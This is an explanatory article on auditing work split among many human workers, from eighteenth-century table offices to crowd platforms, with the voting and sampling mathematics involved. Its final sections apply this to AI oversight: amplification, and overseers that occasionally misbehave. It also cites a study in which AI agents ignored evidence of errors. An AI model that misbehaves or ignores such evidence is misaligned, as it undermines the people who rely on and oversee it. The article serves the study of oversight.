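# Auditing computations carried out by many human workers

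## What is a computation done by many people, and what does auditing it mean?

A computation done by many people is a task that someone splits into small pieces, gives to many workers and reassembles from their answers. Observatories and governments organised such work from the eighteenth century onward to produce astronomical and mathematical tables, and a "computer" then meant a person who did the arithmetic. Online platforms later revived the arrangement for tasks such as labelling photographs. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "human computation" for this newer form, in which large numbers of often unspecified people help solve problems that are hard for AI alone.

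A step is the smallest unit of work that one person receives, together with its input and its answer. A worker carries out steps, usually without seeing the whole task. The coordinator, which may be a person or a program, splits the task, hands out the steps and combines the answers, following a plan called the decomposition. In an audit, someone other than the worker examines whether the steps, their combination and their purpose are as they should be.

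### Calculating offices and crowd platforms

In the 1790s the French government wanted new trigonometric and logarithmic tables, because the metric system divided the right angle decimally and the old tables no longer fitted. It gave the job to Gaspard de Prony, the director of the national land survey. In 1824 de Prony recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he could not have lived long enough to finish by the existing methods, and that he found his solution in Adam Smith's chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin factory. Four or five mathematicians worked out the formulas, seven or eight experienced calculators turned them into starting values, and seventy or eighty workers who needed only addition and subtraction did the rest. Each of these workers received sheets ruled into 100 lines with the top line filled in, and completed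 the other 99.

Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences. In the list of squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, the gaps between neighbours are 1, 3, 5, 7, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Somebody who knows nothing about squares can extend the list by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms and sines behave almost like this over a short stretch of a table, though they need more columns of differences. By de Prony's account, each worker did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, the office did every calculation twice, and in less than two years it produced about 2.3 million numbers, 99 per cent of them by this routine. His headcount is uncertain, since surviving pay lists suggest perhaps 20 or 25 workers at any one time.

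Some human computing projects already had a separate checking role in the 18th century. Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, began publishing the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables for finding longitude at sea, in 1767. *Tabulating the heavens* (Croarken, 2003) describes the small network of human computers who prepared it. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*, Maskelyne hired two computers for the first six months of a year, two more for the second six, and a "comparer" who checked their work and corrected mistakes.

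The largest of these offices was the Math Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 as work relief for the unemployed and employed about 450 people at its height. According to *Prehistory*, a history from NIST, the US standards agency, most of the workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. The workers did not understand negative numbers, so the project gave them black and red pencils and posted the rules on the wall: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and anyone who had to add black to red handed the sheets to Group 2. A planning committee wrote the procedures. According to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, a separate group checked the finished calculations for errors.

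On a crowd platform the workers are strangers to the person who wants the result, and the coordinator is often a program. Amazon opened the best-known platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Its tasks generally paid a few cents each and included labelling data, transcribing audio and completing surveys, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*; more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one point. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform as a full-time job, adds content moderation and government work in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, and describes the work as typically underpaid.

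Amazon Mechanical Turk advertised "human intelligence through an API", meaning an interface that lets one program use another. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported on TurKit, a tool by the MIT doctoral student Greg Little that lets programmers write ordinary code in which some lines send a question to a person and wait for the reply. Soylent, an add-on for a word processor, worked this way. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as Mechanical Turk's closing date, but this way of working does not depend on Mechanical Turk. Many workers had already moved to rival platforms, and newer firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific recruit people to help train AI models.

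### The computation as a graph

De Prony's office and a TurKit program have the same structure, which can be drawn as a graph. Each step is a dot, called a node. An arrow, called an edge, runs from one step to another when the first step's answer is part of the second step's input. The coordinator builds the graph, passes answers along the edges and takes the result from the last node.

The input to a step, *x*, consists of its instructions and any answers from earlier steps. The worker's answer is *a*. The worker has done the step correctly if *a* is what the instructions require given *x*. Correctness is therefore local, so a worker who adds two numbers accurately has done the step correctly even if one of the numbers was already wrong.

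How many results a mistake spoils depends on the shape of the graph. One of de Prony's sheets is a chain in which every line depends on the line above, so an uncorrected mistake in line 10 spoils lines 11 to 100. If two workers start from the same wrong top line, their sheets will match and both will be wrong. In a crowd job where 10,000 people each label one photograph, the graph has no edges between workers, so one mistake spoils only one label.

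Ought, a non-profit research organisation, described a tree-shaped version in a 2018 talk on its Factored Cognition project. One person receives a question and may put subquestions to others, who may do the same in turn. Each person works for a short time, for example 15 minutes, and sees only the question they were given and the answers to their subquestions. To save labour, Ought proposed storing what a worker did in one situation and reusing it whenever an identical situation arose. The tree then becomes a graph in which one node can feed many others, so a bad stored answer reaches all of them.

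### Four audit questions

An auditor can ask four things about such a graph, and a good answer to one of them does not settle the others.

The narrowest question is whether the workers did each step correctly. The auditor needs only the step's input and answer, and can check a step such as an addition by redoing it or having a second worker do it.

*Did the coordinator combine the answers correctly?* To find out, the auditor checks the edges, where answers are copied, sorted and added up. When a minister asked for a portable edition of the tables, de Prony had the office calculate a new one, in duplicate, in nine days, because he expected that extracts from the large tables would take months and contain copying errors.

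The Math Tables Project used arithmetic to check its table of natural logarithms. Two volumes gave ln *n* for whole numbers, and two more gave the logarithm of *n*/10,000, which the project obtained by subtracting 4 ln 10 from each entry. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) explains that the staff added the entries in groups of ten, and each pair of matching sums had to differ by 40 ln 10, or about 92.103. A slip in subtracting or copying would change that difference, but a wrong value of ln *n* would not, because it would appear in both sums and cancel out. To catch wrong values, the project also compared most of its entries, again in groups of ten, with a separate British table, and found no error in either.

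*Was the decomposition the right one?* If de Prony's mathematicians had chosen a formula that lost accuracy halfway down the sheet, the table would have been wrong even if every worker had added perfectly and every answer had reached the right place. Ought similarly says that its trees can in principle run any algorithm, so they fail on a problem only when people working on short tasks could not come up with the right program. The plan also doesn't have to exist before the work starts. A worker may ask "what approach should we take?" as one subquestion and then ask someone else to carry out the approach given in the answer. The decomposition is then itself an answer from the workers, and it needs checking like any other.

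*Is the purpose of the whole acceptable?* During the Second World War, the Math Tables Project did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The participants did not know what they were computing, and they could not have found out by checking the sums. The safety of a computation depends on its purpose as well as on the steps, the combination and the decomposition, which determine whether the result is correct. The purpose may not appear on any worksheet.

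### The auditor's instruments

An audit trail is the stored record of every step, including its input, its answer and who gave that answer. Without one, an auditor may see that the result is wrong but cannot find where the mistake was made. Redundancy means giving the same step to several workers and comparing their answers, as de Prony did with two. A gold question is a step whose answer the coordinator already knows, mixed in with the other steps unannounced to test the worker.

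A certificate is extra output that lets anyone check a result with little work and without trusting whoever produced it. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can add that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and a reader can confirm the claim with one multiplication.

Bandwidth is how much information one person may take in while doing or judging a step. Most of the questions and answers in Ought's examples are no longer than a sentence or two. However, a message may contain a pointer (a reference the worker can open) to something as long as a book. Ought expects low bandwidth to make automation easier and to reduce one class of security weaknesses.

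### Why human steps are harder to audit than machine steps

An auditor who doubts a step in an ordinary computer program can usually rerun it with the same input and check whether the answer is the same. A human worker's state changes between attempts, since they may remember their first answer, be more tired, or have learnt something since. A different worker won't remember the first answer, but if the two workers' answers differ, the auditor still has to find out whether one of them made a mistake or they understood the question differently.

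Engineers measure a machine's reliability by the average time between its failures. Kashima and colleagues argue that this measure suits human computation badly, because hardware rarely causes the trouble and people often make mistakes. They propose measuring the error rate of the answers instead. That rate varies with each worker's knowledge, skill, morale and motives. Commercial platforms attract "spam workers", who try to earn as much as possible with as little effort as possible. Communication is also a difficulty. In *How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*, Vélez, Christian and colleagues (2023) compare a group of people to a network of computers, in which nodes fail and messages go missing, but they note that people do not exchange messages by a protocol imposed by a designer. People interpret what they read, so an instruction that the coordinator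 thinks is clear may mean something else to the worker.

Ought deliberately leaves much of this out of its model. It treats a person as a fixed rule that turns each situation into an action, with no memory from one situation to the next. For simplicity, it also treats all workers as essentially identical, an assumption it calls "obviously false". Short, isolated tasks bring real people closer to the model because nobody works on the problem long enough to build up private knowledge of it, but workers still bring their own beliefs, habits and interests.

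The calculating offices were nevertheless very accurate. According to the NSA's account of the Math Tables Project, few if any errors ever turned up in the project's published tables. De Prony remarked that his cleanest sheets came from the workers with the "most limited intelligence", though he gave no count. Their success is only weak evidence about other kinds of work, because every step was arithmetic with one right answer and the mathematicians had prepared the checks in advance. Neither is true of a step such as judging whether a paragraph supports a conclusion.

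### Why AI alignment researchers took up the subject

The second kind of question is the one that matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Two ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano connect alignment with human computation. Amplification makes a more capable system by letting many copies of an overseer work together. A person who can answer simple questions passes subquestions to copies of themselves, and the copies can do the same, which produces a tree like Ought's. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised form, in which a human answers a question by putting subquestions to other humans, who may do the same, and so on.

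Alignment researchers became interested in these computations because an AI system may one day do work that no single person can check. Ought argued in the 2018 talk that training a system only on whether its outputs look good does not establish what the system is trying to do, because nobody observes the process that produces them. Ought proposed building that process out of small recorded steps that people endorse. A bad outcome could then arise only through a series of steps each approved by a human, which Ought called a better starting point and "far from a guarantee". HCH and amplification thus model the oversight of a capable system as a very large group of people who each do a little, and trust in the result depends on whether anyone can audit such a group.

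The plan was eventually to train an AI system to reproduce what the tree does, since the tree itself would be far too slow to use. A reader of the talk objected that if the training data consist only of the questions at the top and the final answers, the small steps are lost again, and it is hard to see why anyone wrote them down. An auditor of the resulting system would have no intermediate steps to inspect. The early stages of automation that Ought described avoid this problem, because the software imitates one worker at one step and the record of steps is kept.

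## How can one worker's answer be checked?

De Prony's office did every calculation twice, and repeating a step is still the simplest way to check it. If two workers give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the auditor can't tell which. If a third worker repeats the step, the auditor can take a majority vote.

### Repeating the step and voting

Suppose a step has two possible answers, each worker is right with probability *p*, and the workers' errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely. Three workers produce a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A similar sum gives the probability of a correct majority in larger groups.

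| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Voting helps only if workers are right more than half the time. If misleading instructions lower their accuracy to 40 per cent, each extra pair of workers makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

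A coordinator also has to decide how many workers to hire. *CDAS* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that hired Mechanical Turk workers to classify tweets about films and to tag photographs. Liu and colleagues derived a rule that, if the workers' average accuracy μ is above one half, hiring at least −ln(1 − *C*) / (2(μ − ½)²) of them is enough to reach an expected accuracy *C*. For 95 per cent accuracy from workers who average 75 per cent, the rule gives 25 workers after rounding up to an odd number. The rule is conservative by design, and the table above shows that nine are enough. Liu and colleagues therefore used it only as an upper limit and searched below it for the smallest number that would reach *C*.

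With more than two options, there may be no majority. Workers could label the tweets positive, neutral or negative, and for about 15 per cent of the tweets no label received more than half the votes, even when the system hired more workers.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

A plain vote counts careful and careless workers equally. The coordinator can do better if it knows each worker's accuracy. Suppose a step has *m* options, all equally likely to be correct before anyone answers, and a worker of accuracy *a* who makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the *m* − 1 wrong options.

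If option *r* is correct, a worker chooses it with probability *a* and chooses any particular other option with probability (1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1). Multiplying these probabilities over all the workers gives the chance of seeing exactly this set of answers if *r* is correct. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reasoning back from evidence to causes, then gives the probability that *r* is correct given the answers. Most of the factors are the same for every option and cancel. What remains is a factor of (*m* − 1)*a*/(1 − *a*) for each worker who chose *r*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote has the weight

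*w* = ln((*m* − 1)*a* / (1 − *a*))

and the option with the largest total wins.

With two options, a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a worker who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Five of the weaker workers have a combined weight of 2.03, so the strong worker outvotes them, but six have 2.43 and outvote the strong worker. The strong worker is right with probability 54 per cent when five disagree and 44 per cent when six do, so a coordinator who needs 95 per cent certainty should buy more answers before accepting either result.

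The formula gives a weight of zero to a worker who guesses at random, and a negative weight to one who does worse than guessing. In one example from Liu and colleagues, five workers judged a tweet that called the film *Green Lantern* terrible. Three workers, with accuracies of 54, 46 and 31 per cent, answered "positive". The last of these accuracies is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. One worker answered "neutral", and one with an accuracy of 73 per cent answered "negative". A plain vote chose "positive", while the weighted vote gave "negative" a probability of 49.5 per cent and "positive" 32.9 per cent. Across the trials, weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting and reached 99 per cent accuracy with 29 workers.

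### Gold questions

The weights depend on accurate estimates of how often each worker is right. Mechanical Turk kept an approval rate for each worker, the share of their answers that requesters had accepted. Liu and colleagues paid for 500 tasks in which workers reported this rate, and found that it was distributed very differently from workers' accuracy on the tweets. Some requesters approved everything automatically, and a person who is good at one job may be bad at another. A worker who picks only easy tasks may even have a higher approval rate than one who regularly does hard ones.

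Gold questions, whose answers are already known, measure a worker's accuracy on the job itself. Liu and colleagues included 20 in every batch of 100 tweets. They also tried 5 and 10, but only 20 met all of their accuracy targets. This is expensive because a fifth of the paid work produces no new answers. The estimate is still rough, since a worker whose true accuracy is 80 per cent will often score anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent on 20 questions. But 20 are enough to detect guessing, because someone who guesses between two options gets 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts.

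Gold questions can also reveal a misunderstanding. Kashima and colleagues give the example of workers who were supposed to tick "normal mail" but ticked "junk mail" instead. Their accuracy was close to zero, which random guessing would not produce. The coordinator can recover good answers by reversing theirs. With two options, weighted voting does this automatically by giving these workers a negative weight.

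Someone still has to supply the known answers, and workers who learn to recognise the gold questions can take care over those alone.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the workers' accuracies and the correct answers together. According to Kashima and colleagues, its original use was to combine several doctors' diagnoses, and crowdsourcing researchers adopted it much later. The method needs several workers to answer the same set of steps. For workers who label photographs as cats or dogs, it goes as follows:

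1. Use the votes as a first guess at the correct labels. If two of three workers labelled a photograph "cat", treat it as two-thirds cat and one-third dog.
2. Estimate each worker's error rates as if these guesses were true. A worker who labelled that photograph "cat" gets credit for two-thirds of a correct answer. Each worker ends up with a table showing how often they write "cat" or "dog" when the photograph shows a cat, and how often when it shows a dog. Estimate how common cats and dogs are in the same way.
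3. Use the tables to improve the guesses. For each photograph, take the overall share of cats and multiply it by the probability that each worker would give the answer they gave if the photograph showed a cat. Do the same for dogs, then scale the two results so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The table holds more information than a single accuracy figure. A doctor who often misses a disease but never diagnoses it in a healthy patient makes different errors from one who diagnoses it in everybody.

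A coordinator can work out each worker's accuracy from the workers' answers alone. Suppose workers A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of cases. A and C agree in 58 per cent and B and C in 56 per cent. The coordinator can calculate the three accuracies from these agreement rates, but must assume that the workers generally do better than chance, because workers who were right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time would agree at the same rates.

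### Buying answers until chance is an unlikely explanation

The methods described so far do not determine when to stop paying for more answers. AutoMan, a programming system, automates that decision. *AUTOMAN* (Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues, 2012) describes how a programmer writes a question as an ordinary function, sets a budget and chooses a confidence level, 95 per cent by default. AutoMan then posts the question on Mechanical Turk, sets the pay and decides how many workers to ask. It uses only the level of agreement among the answers and does not estimate any worker's accuracy.

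If *n* workers guess at random among *k* options, they all agree with probability *k*(1/*k*)ⁿ. For five options this is 20 per cent with two workers and 4 per cent with three, so AutoMan starts by asking three. If they disagree, it asks more workers and recalculates how many answers must match. With six answers, five must match, because random guessing produces that much agreement less than 1 per cent of the time but produces four or more matches about 8 per cent of the time. With 12 answers, seven must match. AutoMan also requires stronger evidence each time it checks the results, because repeated checks make it more likely that one of them will find agreement by chance.

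In one run, Barowy and colleagues asked which of five cartoon characters did not belong with the others. Two workers chose SpongeBob SquarePants and the third chose Kermit the Frog, so AutoMan posted three more tasks at six cents each. One expired unanswered, and AutoMan posted it again with double the pay and time. After an hour and ten minutes, five of the six answers were SpongeBob. The five workers who agreed received 36 cents in total, and the sixth received nothing.

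Checking a long answer takes fewer workers. Two people who type random seven-digit numbers will match only about once in ten million attempts, so two matching answers are strong evidence against guessing.

*Automan*, a later version of the paper, reports a test on reading car number plates. The test used 72 photographs from the "extremely difficult" part of a standard collection and ran each one twice. AutoMan returned the correct plate in 91.6 per cent of the 144 cases, at an average cost of 12.08 cents and in a median time of less than two minutes. It therefore accepted about 12 wrong readings. The confidence level limits how often guessing alone would produce the agreement. It is not the probability that the answer is right, because people who look honestly at a difficult photograph can misread it in the same way.

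### Work in which no two answers match

Voting works only when workers can give matching answers. If five people shorten the same paragraph, they will probably produce five different versions, and a coordinator can't count votes. Soylent, the word-processor add-on, handles this with a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, which turns open-ended editing into smaller jobs that workers can agree on.

In the Find stage, about ten workers each mark at least one phrase that needs attention, and the program keeps the passages that at least 20 per cent of them marked. In the Fix stage, three to five workers each rewrite one of those passages. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order and vote for the best one or flag the bad ones. Workers who rewrote part of a paragraph may not vote on any rewrites for that paragraph.

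Separating Find from Fix stops workers from choosing the easiest problem. When Soylent's developers asked one person to proofread a paragraph full of errors, the person corrected a single misspelt word, probably the only one that the browser had underlined. Under Find-Fix-Verify, a worker in the Fix stage has to work on the passage that other people chose.

The developers' rule of thumb was that about 30 per cent of raw answers to open-ended tasks are poor. When they tested text shortening, 37 of the 126 suggested rewrites were ungrammatical. The Verify workers rejected 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones, which reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29 per cent to about 20 per cent. Proofreading went better. In five texts with 49 errors, the workers found 33 and correctly fixed 29 of those, although 28 of the 62 different corrections they suggested were ungrammatical. Microsoft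 Word's checker found 15 of the 49 errors.

Some of the remaining faults arose only when workers' edits were combined. In one sentence, two people separately shortened two matching phrases, and one cut the part in brackets while the other cut the main part. Each cut was reasonable, but the sentence no longer fitted together. Checking each rewrite on its own would not have caught this.

### Reviewing an answer or working afresh

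Soylent's Verify workers saw the answers they were judging, which statistical offices call dependent verification. In independent verification, a second worker does the same step without seeing the first answer, and someone then compares the two answers.

Statistical offices faced this problem in "coding", which means turning a written answer, such as a person's occupation, into a number from a standard list. Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and that 13.5 per cent of the occupation codes were still wrong after verification. The error rate fell to almost 8 per cent in the 1975 census, which had fewer variables to code.

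When a step needs judgement, a dependent reviewer is likely to miss more errors. A person who codes an occupation afresh has to search the list for the best number. A reviewer who sees a number already filled in only has to decide whether it looks acceptable, and a vague job description may fit several numbers. Accepting the answer also takes the least work, and a careless approval looks the same as a careful one in the record. The visible answer may also act as an anchor, pulling the reviewer's judgement towards it. Kashima and colleagues cite an experiment in which the previous task influenced how workers labelled the next image. An answer to the question under review could well have a stronger effect.

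Suppose 100 of 1,000 records have the wrong code. If a dependent reviewer catches half of the errors, roughly the share that Soylent's Verify workers caught, 50 remain. If instead a second coder, who is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, codes all the records afresh, and the two coders' errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 records. Some of those errors will still show up because the two wrong codes differ, so at most about 10 escape notice. This method requires a second full round of coding, and a third person has to settle at least 180 disagreements.

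Independent verification is not always worth the extra work. In American health statistics, dependent verification worked better for simple items such as sex, age and place of birth, while independent verification was much more accurate for medical coding, which takes extensive training. Dependent checks are also still in official use. The U.S. Census Bureau ran one on the address lists its staff compiled to measure the coverage of the 2010 census.

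### When workers make the same mistake

Every calculation above that combines several workers' answers assumes that their errors are independent, and whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of error. Ponciano, Brasileiro and colleagues (2014), in *Considering human aspects on strategies for designing and managing distributed human computation*, distinguish three kinds. In a slip, the worker has the right plan but carries out an action badly. In a lapse, the worker forgets an action. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. Slips and lapses tend to fall on different steps for different people, so a second worker will usually expose them. But a wrong plan may come from the instructions, in which case everyone who reads them may make the same mistake.

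The material can also mislead most workers. Liu and colleagues found a tweet whose writer reported that a nephew had said the film *The Last Airbender* "sucks", and added, "I'm disowning him." The writer liked the film, but most workers labelled the tweet negative because of the word "sucks". If each worker has a 30 per cent chance of reading such a tweet correctly, a majority of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 16 per cent. Weighting the votes does not necessarily help, because a worker's average accuracy on ordinary tweets is a poor guide to their accuracy on this one. Later models estimate each question's difficulty as well as each worker's ability.

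Workers may also talk to one another. Vaughan (2016), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, reviews research showing that crowd workers form a network with a rich communication structure, even though platforms present them as separate individuals. She reports that they are generally honest. But if one worker tells another how to read a confusing question, their answers are no longer independent, even if neither intends to cheat.

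Estimating accuracy from agreement is especially vulnerable to this. In the earlier example of three workers answering yes-or-no questions, suppose that B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time but always give the same answer because one copies the other. A works alone, is right 90 per cent of the time, and agrees with each of them in 58 per cent of cases. The same calculation as before now gives B and C an accuracy of 100 per cent and A an accuracy of 58 per cent, so the coordinator would trust the two weak workers completely and almost ignore the good one. Some extensions of the Dawid–Skene method include correlations between workers, but the coordinator then has to estimate these from the same answers. A few gold questions would expose the error, because B and C would get about 40 per cent of them wrong.

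### When competent people disagree

All of these checks also assume that competent people would agree on the step's answer. This assumption failed when AutoMan asked workers how many spoiled apples a picture showed. The workers split almost evenly between two answers because they understood "spoiled" differently. AutoMan followed its procedure correctly and kept buying answers until one was far enough ahead, but the extra answers only showed how most people use the word. It would have been better for a coordinator to look at the split and rewrite the question.

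Lyberg notes that expert census coders can differ considerably, so offices often have three or more experts code the same record and define the majority's choice as the true code. Experts can also disagree with their own earlier codes. In the evaluation of the 1970 census, five expert coders coded the same material twice and changed a considerable share of their codes, even though they supplied the "true" codes used to measure everyone else's errors.

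Such inconsistency can badly distort comparisons of answers over time. An early Swedish study of a labour force survey found that only 40 per cent of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest were coding errors. The same inconsistency affects a gold question if its answer comes from a single expert, because a competent worker may be marked wrong for choosing a code that another expert would have chosen.

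## How do errors build up over many steps, and how much checking is enough?

Workers who are right 99 per cent of the time are accurate enough to label photographs, but they would almost certainly ruin a long calculation in which a single wrong step spoils the result. In a computation of 1,000 steps, they would make ten errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance that they get every step right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

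### Voting at every step

The coordinator can give each step to three workers and pass the majority answer on to the next step. The majority is wrong if exactly two workers are wrong or all three are, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 1 in 3,400. The chance that all 1,000 majorities are right is therefore (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent.

With five workers, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three workers out of five, so the main term is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², and the cases with four or five wrong workers add very little. The chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 100,000, so all 1,000 majorities are right 99 per cent of the time.

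| Workers per step | Chance of a wrong majority | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost never |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | almost never |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Adding two workers to a step makes a wrong majority at least 25 times less likely. One more worker has to be wrong, which multiplies the probability by about 0.01, while the number of ways to choose the wrong workers grows less than fourfold. The chance that at least one of *n* steps goes wrong is at most *n* times the chance for one step. A computation 25 times as long therefore needs only two more workers per step to stay as reliable, so the number of workers per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A coordinator who uses five workers per step for a thousand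 steps needs nine per step for a million.

The voting has to happen at every step. If several teams each did the whole computation and compared only their final results, each team would finish without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, so the vote would almost never include a correct result.

The calculation also assumes that workers doing the same step make mistakes independently. Suppose one step in 1,000, on average, has instructions that nearly everyone misreads. A computation of 1,000 steps then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such step, and hiring more workers cannot raise its reliability much above that.

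### What a random sample can show

Redundancy multiplies the work of the whole computation by three or five. Checking a random sample of the steps takes less work. If 1 per cent of a very large number of steps are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 steps can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

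Checking a random sample of steps measures how often workers are wrong, but it does not certify the result of any one computation. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the result depends on it, checking 300 steps finds the error only 30 per cent of the time.

According to *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of *b* bad items among *n* should check about *n*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)) items. If the auditor put each item back after checking it, about 3*n*/*b* draws would be enough. Some of those draws would repeat an item, and the first formula counts only the different items.

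| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 950 |
| 2 | 51% | 777 |
| 5 | 83% | 451 |
| 10 | 97% | 259 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 58 |

Aslam, Popa and Rivest developed the method for elections in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. Sampling suits elections because a few miscounted ballots rarely change the winner, so the auditor can set *b* to the smallest number of errors that would change it. In the 1,000-step computation that number is one, so the auditor has to check almost every step.

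An auditor could try to certify the result indirectly, by showing that the workers rarely make mistakes. For 1,000 single answers to have a 99 per cent chance of all being right, the error rate must be about 1 in 100,000. To establish that rate, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 similar steps from other computations and find no errors.

An error that spreads may still be hard to find, because an addition can be correct for its inputs even when one of those inputs is wrong. Work that needs judgement can behave differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines AI agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific work, and reports that one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A random sample is more likely to include errors from such a cluster than a single isolated error, but the auditor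 then has to follow the audit trail back to the first mistake.

### Results that need only a few checks

Some results change little when a few inputs are bad, and an auditor can certify these by checking a small sample. *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets* (Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) studies computations on datasets where some records are invalid and checking whether a record is valid takes effort. The auditor wants to know whether the result is close to what the valid records alone would give.

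To check the largest value in a list, the auditor needs to check only the record with that value. For a sum of positive numbers, the auditor picks records at random with probability proportional to their value. If invalid records make up more than 1 per cent of the sum, each pick has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting one, so 300 picks find one at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of picks needed is the same whether the list has a thousand records or a billion. When the auditor finds an invalid record, they remove it and start again.

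Gouleakis and colleagues use the example of a 2012 Facebook vote in which the retailer Walmart asked customers to choose the store that would host a performance by the rapper Pitbull. A prank campaign sent him to Kodiak, a remote island in Alaska. Walmart could have checked the locations of a small sample of the people who voted for the Kodiak store. It could not have learned how the pranksters would have voted if they had been honest, because the method only detects records that should not count.

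The other extreme is a function that equals 1 if every record is valid and 0 otherwise. Gouleakis and colleagues point out that no auditor can certify it without checking a large share of the records. A computation in which every step must be right is of this kind.

### When auditors reject good steps

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose an auditor checks every step of a correct 100-step computation and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each step. The computation passes only if every step passes, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a correct 1,000-step computation, the chance is about 0.004 per cent.

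False alarms can outnumber real errors. If one worker answers each step, the 1,000-step computation contains ten wrong steps on average. An auditor who catches 90 per cent of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good ones will reject about nine bad steps and ten good ones. If three workers vote on each step first, only about 0.3 wrong steps remain on average. The auditor still rejects about ten good steps, so only about one rejection in 38 is correct.

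The coordinator should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to check the step again. If a step counts as bad only when two independent auditors both reject it, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent and a correct 100-step computation passes 99 per cent of the time. However, if each auditor catches 90 per cent of errors, only 81 per cent of errors will be caught by both. A majority vote of three auditors catches 97 per cent of errors and passes 97 per cent of correct 100-step computations, but it requires a third check.

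Detecting an error also helps only if someone responds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read the full records of 95 failed runs by systems of several AI agents working together. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.

### Making rare misbehaviour rarer

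Christiano applied the arithmetic of voting to safety under the name "reliability amplification". He starts with an overseer who is usually corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative towards the people served and helpful when they try to notice and correct mistakes, but who very occasionally misbehaves by chance. Amplification makes this misbehaviour more likely to matter because it combines the work of several copies of the overseer. If each of ten copies misbehaves 1 per cent of the time and any one of them can spoil the joint answer, the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time. Groups made up of such groups would soon fail almost every time.

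Christiano's remedy is to have three agents discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that one agent misbehaves. The method fails if two or more misbehave, which has a probability of about 3ε². The chance that exactly one misbehaves is about 3ε. If the system then picked at random from all three proposals, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would again be about ε. The method therefore helps only if the well-behaved agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always recognise them, the failure rate falls to about 3ε², so a rate of 1 per cent becomes 0.03 per cent.

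Whether this is enough depends on the initial value of ε. Suppose each round combines ten copies, any of which can spoil the answer, and then takes an error-free majority vote among three such groups. An initial failure rate of 1 per cent rises to 2.6 per cent after one round, 13 per cent after two and 86 per cent after three. An initial rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent after one round and 0.003 per cent after two. The break-even rate is about 1 in 300.

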